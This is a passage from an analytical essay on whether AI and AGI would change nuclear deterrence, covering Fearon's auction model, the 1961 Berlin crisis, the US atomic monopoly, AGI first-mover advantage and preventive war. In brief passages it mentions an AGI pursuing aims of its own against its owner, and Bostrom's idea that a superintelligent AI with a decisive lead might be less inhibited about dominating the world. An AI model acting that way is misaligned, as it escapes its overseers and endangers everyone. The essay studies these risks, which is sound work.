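The sceptics have trouble explaining the same behaviour. Fiona Cunningham, writing with Talmadge and colleagues, found nothing in Green's documents showing how American leaders expected a better arsenal to make Moscow back down while Moscow could still destroy a handful of American cities. She also pointed to China, which for decades kept a small force meant only for retaliation. She suggested that a book testing the thesis on China would probably be called *The Revolution that Succeeded*. China has since been expanding its arsenal, and in 2022 the US Defense Department forecast about 1,500 warheads by 2035. That weakens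 her example, though a government might expand its arsenal only because it is worried about its second-strike force.

Both camps accept that states can do nuclear harm without military victory. They also disagree less about war than their titles suggest. The review essay *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) notes that the sceptics concede that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely. India and Pakistan, for example, exchanged air strikes in 2019 but stopped well short of major war. Brodie's narrow conclusion has therefore held up better than the hope that nuclear powers would stop competing, and only his conclusion can justifiably be applied to AI.

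### The wrestling match and the auction

If nuclear rivals keep competing but cannot risk all-out war, something other than victory must decide who gets their way. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), compares intense conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. The stronger wrestler can throw the other even if he cares less about winning.

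A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks. Either side can raise the danger of nuclear war or do limited nuclear damage, and the side willing to bear more danger or damage tends to prevail. A side defeated on the battlefield can still do both. How much each side cares about the outcome therefore matters at least as much as the strength of its conventional forces.

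Fearon's main example is North Korea. By his figures it has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. In earlier times a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. North Korea no longer needs a protector to deter an invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they haven't made an invasion safe or forced Kim Jong Un to stop developing his own. Kim plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

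The example doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because nobody invaded North Korea between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It had a defence treaty with China and artillery within range of Seoul, and Fearon himself mentions how exposed Seoul is to conventional bombardment. Nuclear weapons probably made North Korea safer, but it is hard to tell by how much.

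Fearon infers from the auction model that neither wealth nor battlefield strength gained from AI would let a state conquer a nuclear-armed one. If AI multiplied a country's output and the country spent the proceeds on an unbeatable army, it would win a war that worked like a wrestling match. But the better its invasion of a nuclear-armed state went, the more reason the defender would have to use or threaten its nuclear weapons. AI could change this only if it let the invader destroy those weapons first or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets, and Fearon thinks both unlikely.

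His inference applies to fewer states and fewer interests than it may seem to. A country without nuclear weapons cannot enter the auction unless a nuclear-armed ally bids for it. Even a nuclear power may not risk its cities over a stretch of disputed border. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory in such cases.

### Berlin, 1961

The two models treat the same facts about the Berlin crisis differently. West Berlin lay about 100 miles inside communist territory, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been threatening its western status since late 1958. In July 1961 Kennedy was deciding whether to mobilise more forces.

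As a contest of conventional strength, the Berlin crisis was hopeless for the West. Soviet and allied forces greatly outnumbered Western forces around the city. If they had destroyed an American division on the motorway to Berlin, the Western allies would have had to attack a far stronger army to reach the city. Moscow should have been able to take Berlin or frighten the West into bargaining it away. Gavin doubts that the United States would have promised to defend such a place at all in a world without nuclear weapons.

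The auction model starts from how much each government cared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both governments count a nuclear war as a loss of 100, while Washington counts losing West Berlin as a loss of 5 and Moscow counts taking it as a gain of 2. Washington will stand firm while the risk of war stays below 5 per cent, but Moscow will press on only while it stays below about 2 per cent. If the risk climbs to 3 per cent, Moscow stops and Washington does not, although Moscow has the stronger army in the area. Doubling the number of Soviet tanks changes none of these figures. Another thousand American warheads would hardly change them either, because the loss from a nuclear war is already close to total.

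Schelling gave Kennedy similar advice in a paper that the president read that July. According to Gavin, Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should use them to raise the level of risk, not to win the battle, and should choose targets for the message that destroying them would send. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on Kennedy. Gavin warns that Soviet commanders might have taken a small strike for the start of a general attack and launched everything they had before they lost it.

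In August 1961 East Germany closed the border and began building a wall around West Berlin. Western troops stayed, and the Soviet Union did not seize the city. The auction model explains better than the wrestling match why the side with the weaker army kept its position. But the United States then had a large lead in nuclear weapons, so a sceptic could say that strength decided the outcome. The auction model is also too easy to fit to past events, since people usually judge how much a government cared by whether it gave way.

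If AI had given the western allies an army able to fight its way through to Berlin, they would have won a contest decided by strength alone. But in a contest over who would accept more nuclear risk, Moscow would have had to choose between giving way and raising that risk, as Washington did in 1961. Battlefield strength therefore keeps some value between nuclear powers, because it can force the other side to take the next dangerous step. But the allies could not safely have marched on to Moscow, because the Soviet government would have accepted almost any risk to stop them there.

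### Would AI meet Brodie's premises?

Fearon asks whether AI would undo the effects of nuclear weapons. A separate question is whether AI could have similar effects, so that two states armed with it would find war with each other pointless. The answer depends on the same four premises.

Brodie could be confident about the harm because a bomb of known power does much the same to one city as to another. The harm from AI depends on what people use it for and how well the victim has prepared. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, although Russia had every incentive to use its full abilities against Ukraine. AI may make such attacks far worse, but a government deciding whether to risk a war could not know in advance how much damage they would do, whereas it can with a nuclear attack.

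Defence is also possible. A country can absorb a few drones, as London absorbed the few V-1s that got through. Weisiger notes that both sides in Ukraine protect themselves with jamming and even netting. Operators can also disconnect critical computers from outside networks (air-gapping), and he thinks an AGI could not reliably overcome this. These defences are imperfect, but they are worth having when each successful attack does limited damage.

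Superiority matters a good deal more with AI than with nuclear weapons. D'Ambruoso (2021) summarises the nuclear-revolution view in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, which holds that a small nuclear force and a large one are functionally equivalent. But when AI-guided weapons fight other weapons, an army with more drones, better software or faster factories has an advantage. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefits will go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient. Such a country has good reason to want more weapons than its rival.

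The last premise fits AI best, since cyberattacks and propaganda can reach a population whose army is undefeated. But the V-2 could also do this, and it didn't change the purpose of force because the harm it did was bearable.

An army improved by AI is therefore a means of winning wars, whereas Brodie thought the bomb had made averting war the chief purpose of armies. Fearon credits drones, another new military technology, with helping Azerbaijan, which used them early, to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it disputed with Armenia, and with helping Ukraine hold back Russia. If machines do most of the fighting and dying, AI could also make war less painful for the side that starts it, and leaders may find it easier to begin. Schelling remarked that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle, since it has nobody inside to frighten.

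AI might still discourage attacks by making them fail. Fearon guesses that it will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and more accurate weapons can find them. He adds that commanders who suspect enemy hackers are in their systems may lose confidence in any complicated operation. This would also be deterrence, but unlike Brodie's, which does not depend on stopping the attacker's army, it would last only until somebody found a way to attack successfully.

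Weisiger also doubts that superior intelligence would make victory easy. Armies at war avoid being predictable, so even a perfect planner would sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come, and it could have ended with the attackers surrounded. He argues that an AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that the gamble could still fail. These are reasons to expect AI to win fewer wars than enthusiasts hope, not reasons to think that winning would stop being the purpose of force.

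### Harms that come closer

Other uses of AI resemble nuclear weapons more than a better army does, because their target is society itself.

| Form of harm | Is it certain and unbearable? | Can the victim prevent it? | Does having more of the weapon matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on power, water and finance | It might be unbearable but is far from certain | In part, by repairing flaws and isolating systems | Yes, because each flaw may work only once |
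| Engineered disease | It might be unbearable, but its course is hard to predict | In part, with vaccines, after a delay | Very little, if the disease spreads by itself |
| Mass deception | Its effects are uncertain and may be slow | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these requires military victory. An engineered disease comes closest to meeting the other premises. Its great drawback is that it might infect the attacker's own people, which Fearon counts among the obstacles to states using biological weapons. AI might also help doctors design vaccines. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups. They often have no cities to threaten in return, so Brodie's argument gives little reassurance about them.

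A cyberattack has a different weakness as a threat. Schelling argued that a threat of harm influences people only if they understand what will happen and how to avoid it. A government can parade its missiles without making them less dangerous, but if it reveals the software flaw it plans to exploit, the other side will repair it. Mass deception is even less useful as a threat, because it works best when people do not know that anyone is deceiving them, and a harm they do not know about cannot deter them.

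### Does AGI change what war is?

Some military writers claim that AGI would change the nature of war as well as its purpose. The phrase "nature of war" comes from the study of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. He defined war as an act of violence to make an opponent do our will, and thought that passion, chance and political purpose were always present in it. His followers distinguish this permanent nature from war's character, which changes with weapons and tactics. Brodie did not think the bomb had made Clausewitz obsolete, and later judged that Herman Kahn's Cold War study *On Thermonuclear War* supplemented Clausewitz but did not replace him.

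In *Military Strategy Magazine*, Baptiste Alloui-Cros argued that AI would not change the nature of war either. He regarded it as a tool that speeds up decisions, carries human biases and serves people who remain free to choose how they fight. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, thought this was probably correct for the AI then available, but that a conscious superintelligence might be different. With almost no human error or confusion, it could wage what Clausewitz had dismissed as "war by algebra", in which the two sides compare their strengths instead of fighting. Compagnoni imagined two such commanders calculating who would win and each destroying its own forces accordingly.

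The idea is ingenious, but it requires each side to know what the other has. A weaker state has reason to exaggerate its forces and a stronger one to hide its best weapons, and either might expose its forces to attack by proving what it has. Greater intelligence would not remove these motives. Compagnoni concedes that perfect knowledge is impossible in practice. Fearon points out that if a general chooses his line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can know the result before the order goes out. Some battles might become unnecessary, but governments would still use violence or the threat of it for political ends, which Clausewitz would recognise as war.

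Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, goes much further. He describes "phantasmal war", in which an AGI attacks a society's shared sense of reality. No army needs to win a battle, and the losers may never realise that there was a war. The AGI might flood the country with convincing fakes, crash its financial markets and cripple its infrastructure until people could no longer tell what was true. In one of his scenarios, China's AGI makes four-fifths of Taiwan's population stop wanting to resist unification almost overnight. The rest seem to be mostly people who rarely use social media or computers.

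Zweibelson believes that the first country to build AGI might gain an advantage that no nuclear arsenal could deter. He also predicts a final conflict, after which war as people have known it would end. He calls this view "techno-eschatology", after the religious study of the end of the world.

His evidence is mostly imagined scenarios, and the Taiwan scenario depends on a kind of persuasion nobody has achieved. Weisiger denies that even a perfectly worded message could turn citizens and soldiers against their core interests, and he expects people who suspect foreign propaganda to resist harder. Fearon thinks the likelier result is more distrust and division. That would be serious damage, but a confused and divided country can still have a working nuclear force. To make a nuclear-armed country safe to conquer, an AGI would have to control the people who can order a launch. Fearon admits he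 does not know what could be done about an AGI that could do this.

Another of Zweibelson's scenarios counts against his argument. Russia, far behind in the race for AGI, sets off four nuclear weapons in orbit. Within days every satellite in low and middle orbits is gone, the world economy is in chaos, and other governments cannot agree on a military response. He presents this as a danger of the AGI race, and it is one, but it also shows a country with no AGI doing enormous harm to countries that have it, as Fearon's auction model would predict.

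Zweibelson is more convincing when he points out that a nuclear weapon does only what its makers designed it to do, whereas an AGI might pursue aims of its own. Brodie never had to consider a weapon that could act against its owner. If an AGI did, the argument that two governments can deter each other would be of little use, because the threat would no longer come from a government whose cities could be destroyed in retaliation.

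Leaders' beliefs about AGI could matter even if Zweibelson is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AGI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. Zweibelson writes that the prospect of a rival winning the race might lead some states to consider a nuclear first strike. A leader who shared his view would have a motive to attack before the rival won, while one who agreed with Fearon could wait.

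## Whether the first state to build advanced AI would hold a monopoly

A leader would attack to stop a rival from building AGI first only if they believed that coming first brings a lasting advantage. The United States built the first atomic bomb and was the only country to have one for four years. That period is the closest historical evidence of what an AI monopoly might be worth, and Washington was less comfortable during it than the word "monopoly" suggests.

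### What the American monopoly bought

For most of that time the monopoly rested on very few weapons. According to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), a history of American nuclear planning, the United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. It kept none of them assembled. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry one. President Truman was shocked when the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told him in April 1947 how small the stockpile was. It reached about 170 bombs in 1949.

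Those who expected the most from the bomb as a means of coercion were disappointed. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing, and the conference ended in deadlock. Over the next three years Moscow tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though not the ones adapted to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal kept the city going until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Iran looks more like a success, since Soviet troops left the north of the country in 1946 under American and UN pressure. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have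 found no record of it.

American officers doubted that the bomb could even win a war. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to prevent the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. Blackett had said much the same about small stocks of bombs in 1948.

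The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe while American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Nobody can confirm this deterrent effect, because it is unclear whether Stalin ever wanted to attack.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later the CIA, whose analysts had not yet heard about the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for one. American superiority outlasted the monopoly. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. But superiority did not make everyday disputes easy to win either. Weisiger points out how often nuclear powers have struggled against countries without the bomb, and doubts that even a new nuclear monopoly would change that.

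### Why nobody attacked to preserve it

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear lead while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann also favoured a preventive attack.

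Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later led campaigns against nuclear weapons, was the most surprising advocate. In 1946 he proposed that the West press the Soviet Union to join an international authority over atomic weapons, even at the risk of war, and he expected Moscow to give way. He was blunter in a talk at Westminster School in November 1948. Newspapers reported that he saw three possibilities: a war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a war afterwards, or submission. His admirers and critics still argue about whether he was recommending war or only the threat of it. The threat would have had little force if Moscow shared Harmon's view of what the bombs could do.

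NSC 68, the strategy paper that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, gave the government's reasons for not attacking the Soviet Union first. It argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and would probably not force the Soviet Union to capitulate, and that Soviet troops could respond by taking most of Europe and Asia. That August, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country might start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the idea.

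Washington considered preventive action again as China approached its first nuclear test. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 John F. Kennedy was alarmed enough to have his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, and that attacking the nuclear sites could at best buy time. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked unilateral attack, and China tested its bomb a month later.

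The United States therefore twice let an adversary acquire the most powerful weapon in existence, although it was far stronger both times. American officials were patient because they thought a Soviet or Chinese bomb would make the world more dangerous but would not leave the United States helpless. A government that expected a rival's AGI to leave it helpless would have more reason to intervene, so it might not be as patient.

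### How the first AGI might bring dominance

That expectation rests on a series of claims about what would follow from being first. Bostrom set out most of them in 2014, and later writers have filled in the rest:

1. One state or company builds AGI while its rivals are still some way behind.
2. Its AGI speeds up AI research, so the lead grows.
3. The leader reaches superintelligence before anyone catches up.
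4. Superintelligence produces new weapons or wealth faster than rivals can respond.
5. These are enough to overcome the rivals' existing forces, including their nuclear weapons.

Bostrom thought the third step depended mostly on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. He called the passage fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or longer. Competitors in past technology races were often between a few months and a few years apart, so a fast passage would probably be over before the second project had begun its own, whereas a slow one would leave several projects in contention.

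The second step has gained the most support since he wrote. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it has arguably begun, because AI engineering now depends so heavily on AI coding agents. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also think a small American lead could compound into a much larger one.

For the fourth step, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND distinguish two routes, which are the first two problems in their paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). One is a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defences. In March 2025 Mitre warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that such a weapon might emerge suddenly and give a significant first-mover advantage (The Washington Times, 2025). The other is a systemic shift in power, in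 which AGI improves so many parts of a country's economy and armed forces that the balance changes without a single decisive weapon. Mitre and Predd recommend preparing for both. In their view, though, most breakthroughs have had no immediate decisive effect, with nuclear weapons a rare exception, and a country's ability to adopt a breakthrough has mattered more than getting it first.

A small difference in ability could still have a large effect. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example from military planning. Suppose an attacker leaves open a supply route that looks safe for six successive decisions and turns out to be a trap at the seventh. A defender whose AI can reliably look only five or six decisions ahead will take the route. An AI that can look seven ahead will refuse it, so the improvement from six to seven saves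 the defender's army even though the improvement from five to six gained nothing. A country that crosses several such thresholds before its enemy can set traps that the enemy cannot detect. The example shows how an advantage could appear abruptly, though a cautious commander might escape many traps by avoiding anything that looks too easy.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, but Fearon disagrees. Patell and Guest note that the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to less than a disaster, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

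Bostrom also considered why the United States had not used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. He suggested that a superintelligent AI with a similar lead might be less inhibited, since it would have fewer doubts about the outcome and no reluctant subordinates to persuade. But judging by Harmon's estimates, Washington lacked the means as well as the will. The late 1940s therefore provide little evidence of how a state with a decisive advantage would behave, because no state has yet had one over all its rivals.

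The historian Hal Brands argues in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), a collection he edited, that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage." Alnajar, who reviewed the book, objects that its contributors undermine this claim. Mark Leonard predicts in his chapter that AI will become a commodity, which would erase any first-mover advantage. Brands himself writes that first movers are eventually overtaken, but Alnajar points out that he applies this only to the leads of America's rivals.

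The US nuclear monopoly gives Brands's argument mixed support. No great-power war broke out while it lasted, but the Soviet Union still blockaded Berlin, and Stalin responded to Hiroshima by giving his own bomb programme everything its leaders asked for. An advantage that reassures the state that holds it also gives other states a reason to catch up quickly, so Brands's argument is strongest if they cannot do so.

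### Electricity's slow start

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power through its spread across an economy rather than through its invention. That spread takes decades and favours countries with many competent engineers over countries with the best inventors. Before 1914 Germany dominated the newest industry, synthetic chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to how widely American firms adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts.

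Electricity is the usual example of the delay. Thomas Edison opened his power station in lower Manhattan in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half only around 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left the old shafts and belts in place. The large gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

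Pruet and colleagues think that users of AI may be at the same early stage. They argue that general-purpose advances have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, invented to help merchant ships find their longitude, brought distant countries within reach of European navies. Several officials they interviewed considered adoption the decisive problem for armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, similarly argues that a state which built AGI would gain power only once it used AGI to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

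AI may spread faster than electricity did because, unlike electricity, it can help workplaces reorganize around it. It can write the software that connects it to an old system and teach the staff to use it. It is also delivered over computers and networks that people already have, whereas electricity required new wiring. Pruet and colleagues estimate that about one person in ten was using large AI models less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. If AI speeds up research, there will also be far more technology to adopt. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

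According to Rendall and colleagues, sceptics reply that even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production. This seems right for ships, missiles and power stations, which need materials, workers and testing. It is much less convincing for software, such as tools for attacking computer networks or analysing intelligence, which a country can distribute in an afternoon. Electricity's timetable is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast AI could change an army's equipment, but a poor one to how fast it could change what the army knows.

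But faster adoption wouldn't necessarily help the leader, because an AI that makes itself easy to adopt does so in every country that has it. If the second-best system is nearly as good and its owners are better at using it, they could gain more than the inventor, just as the United States gained more from chemistry than Germany did despite having fewer leading chemists. The leader's advantage then depends on how long other countries are unable to obtain or match the best system.

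### Leads measured in months

The nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one. Leads in AI have been much shorter. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests. R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it.

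In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are still some months behind the strongest American systems. By Epoch's estimate, the average American lead in AI has been about a seventh as long as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

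An AGI monopoly would not necessarily last seven months. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly because any working atomic bomb could destroy a city. No comparable event shows when one AI system equals another. A rival that matches the leader's earlier test scores may still lack what the leader has developed since, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

Followers have also learned a lot from leaders who sell their products to the public. DeepSeek's researchers could see that it was possible to build a model that reasoned at length, and roughly how well such a model worked. A government that kept its best system secret would give away less, but it would also attract more spies. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

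AI may also speed up research, so that a lead of a few months represents much more progress. Suppose that two countries are seven months apart, and that AI makes research ten times faster once it passes a certain level. The leader then has seven months of fast research before its rival reaches that level, and makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 months, or nearly six years, at the old pace. When the rival speeds up too, it is still only seven months behind by the calendar, but the gap in progress is equivalent to more years of research at the old pace than the American nuclear monopoly lasted. The example assumes that the acceleration is abrupt and that nothing leaks. If both countries speed up gradually, or the rival steals the method in the second month, most of the advantage disappears.

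The strength of a monopoly also depends on quantity. In 1946 the United States knew how to make atomic bombs but had only enough plutonium and uranium for a handful, so its monopoly was weak at first. An AI developer can run as many copies of a finished model as its computers allow, and Pruet and colleagues put the number of specialised AI chips in the United States at more than five million. Scarcity therefore would not weaken an American AI monopoly in its first months as it weakened the nuclear one. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips would end the monopoly while remaining well behind, much as the Soviet Union did in 1950.

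The first nuclear state had a long lead but a small arsenal, and AI seems likely to reverse both. An AI monopoly could be shorter but more useful while it lasted, which might tempt a government to use it.

### Would a state fight over an AGI monopoly?

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025) have examined the temptation to attack preventively most closely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they worked through three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

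They trace the pressure to four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from their study in his newsletter. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.) The variables are the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Applying the first three to the late 1940s and to AGI suggests why preserving a monopoly might be the greater temptation:

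| Variable | United States, 1945–49 | State trying to prevent a rival's AGI monopoly | State trying to preserve its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Serious but survivable | Possibly ruinous, but speculative until AGI exists | Loss of a lead whose value it has seen for itself |
| Would an attack work? | Doubtful with so few bombs | Doubtful, since the rival can hide or copy its work | Better odds if AGI helps to plan and carry it out |
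| Cost | Probable loss of Western Europe | Possible nuclear retaliation | The same, unless AGI has weakened the rival's forces |

The American case also counts against their ranking, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly and didn't attack to keep it. For the ranking to hold, an AGI monopoly would have to give its owner better military options than the atomic bomb gave Truman. Against a nuclear-armed rival, that depends on the disputed fifth step of the argument for dominance, so anyone who rejects that step should worry less about the leading state starting a war. They might still worry about what that state's leaders believe, because Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover.

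A formula from Patell and Guest makes the rival's side of the calculation clearer. In their model, a state that is falling behind will refrain from attacking as long as

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

where *p* is the chance that the leader will use its dominance against the state, *c* is the cost to the state of a preventive war, and *V* is what it would lose if the leader did dominate it. Suppose that a government counts domination as a loss of 100 and a limited conflict as a loss of 20. It will attack once it puts the chance of being dominated above 20 per cent. If it expects the conflict to become a nuclear war, which it counts as a loss of 90, it will hold back until the chance exceeds 90 per cent.

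The model assumes an attack is certain to succeed. If it has only an even chance of working, the threshold for the limited conflict doubles to 40 per cent, and no degree of fear can justify the nuclear war. This is probably the main reason to agree with Burdette and Demelash that a major war over AGI is unlikely. It also means the danger grows if a state thinks it can sabotage its rival with little harm to itself.

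A promise not to dominate anyone would lower *p*, but Patell and Guest explain why it would be hard to believe. Once the leader had the power to break it, the gains from doing so might be enormous, and the officials who made it might have been replaced or changed their minds. Leaving AI to private companies might not reassure rivals either. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the best Go player in the world, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, or how long it would last, because such a rival needs only modest reassurance to stay below the threshold.

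Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that anyone would attack: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They expect this restraint to weaken if a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a leader might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

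Officials and their advisers are already thinking about intervention. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises in which participants who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, faster than normal government procedures would allow. CNAS wants the US government to rehearse the decision to act against a Chinese AGI project, including what would justify acting and what means to use. This is in tension with its argument that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, though a government can reasonably rehearse for something it thinks improbable.

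### Fear and overconfidence

These arguments mostly treat fear as the danger. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to become useless. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who studies how people behave in wargames, has found surprisingly little preemption driven by fear. In her chapter for Brands's volume, she draws on her own games and other experiments to conclude that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to lead to preemption.

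In one set of games, which she and two colleagues reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), 580 players managed a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems were vulnerable to one. Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. The greater danger came from teams that had the cyber weapon, because confidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Worryingly, though, vulnerability made players more willing to automate nuclear launches or hand authority over them to subordinates.

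These games are only indirect evidence about AGI. Players don't risk their lives, and the weakness they faced was a flaw in one system, which is less frightening than permanent subjection to a rival. The games also tested preemption during a crisis, whereas a state trying to stop an AGI project would be acting to prevent a decline that might be years away. Even so, the results fit Burdette and Demelash's finding better than they fit the common view that a state falling behind would attack out of desperation. If Schneider is right about confidence, other states should watch the state that already has AGI most carefully, because it has the most reason to be confident in its weapons.

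## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A state would have the most reason for confidence if its AI could stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. The lessons drawn from mutual vulnerability would then no longer apply. Disputes that now depend largely on who will accept more nuclear risk would again depend on which side is stronger.

In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) describe three ways to disarm a nuclear power. An attacker could destroy the rival's weapons in a first strike, disable the systems that carry the order to launch, or shoot the missiles down in flight. It could also combine these, using missile defences against the few weapons that survived. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive, but others disagree.

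### The case that AI could do it

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) draws an analogy with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this disparity to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military invention into less than a decade, a state one to three years ahead could have a similar advantage over everyone else.

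He thinks advanced AI would probably be enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

The Gulf War is a poor precedent for disarming a nuclear power. Iraq fired about 90 Scud missiles from mobile launchers, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Coalition aircraft hunted the launchers throughout the war, but a survey commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Decoys and ordinary lorries looked much like launchers from the air. If the Scuds had carried nuclear warheads, the coalition's superiority in tanks would not have protected Tel Aviv. Sensors have improved greatly since 1991, but a military lead large enough to win a land war in four days may still be too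 small to destroy an enemy's nuclear missiles before they are launched.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely less on particular weapons. They expect superintelligence to speed up all military invention, and superweapons to follow. Showing that one proposed weapon would not work therefore cannot refute their argument, but its generality also makes it hard to judge how likely they are to be right. Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, objects that we cannot discuss policy sensibly if we may credit AGI with anything the laws of physics allow. Racing to build such an AGI would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with those powers.

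Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more specific. They describe three pathways by which AI could undermine nuclear deterrence:

- autonomous weapons could attack command systems and nuclear forces very quickly, or do so much damage without crossing a clear nuclear threshold that the victim escalates;
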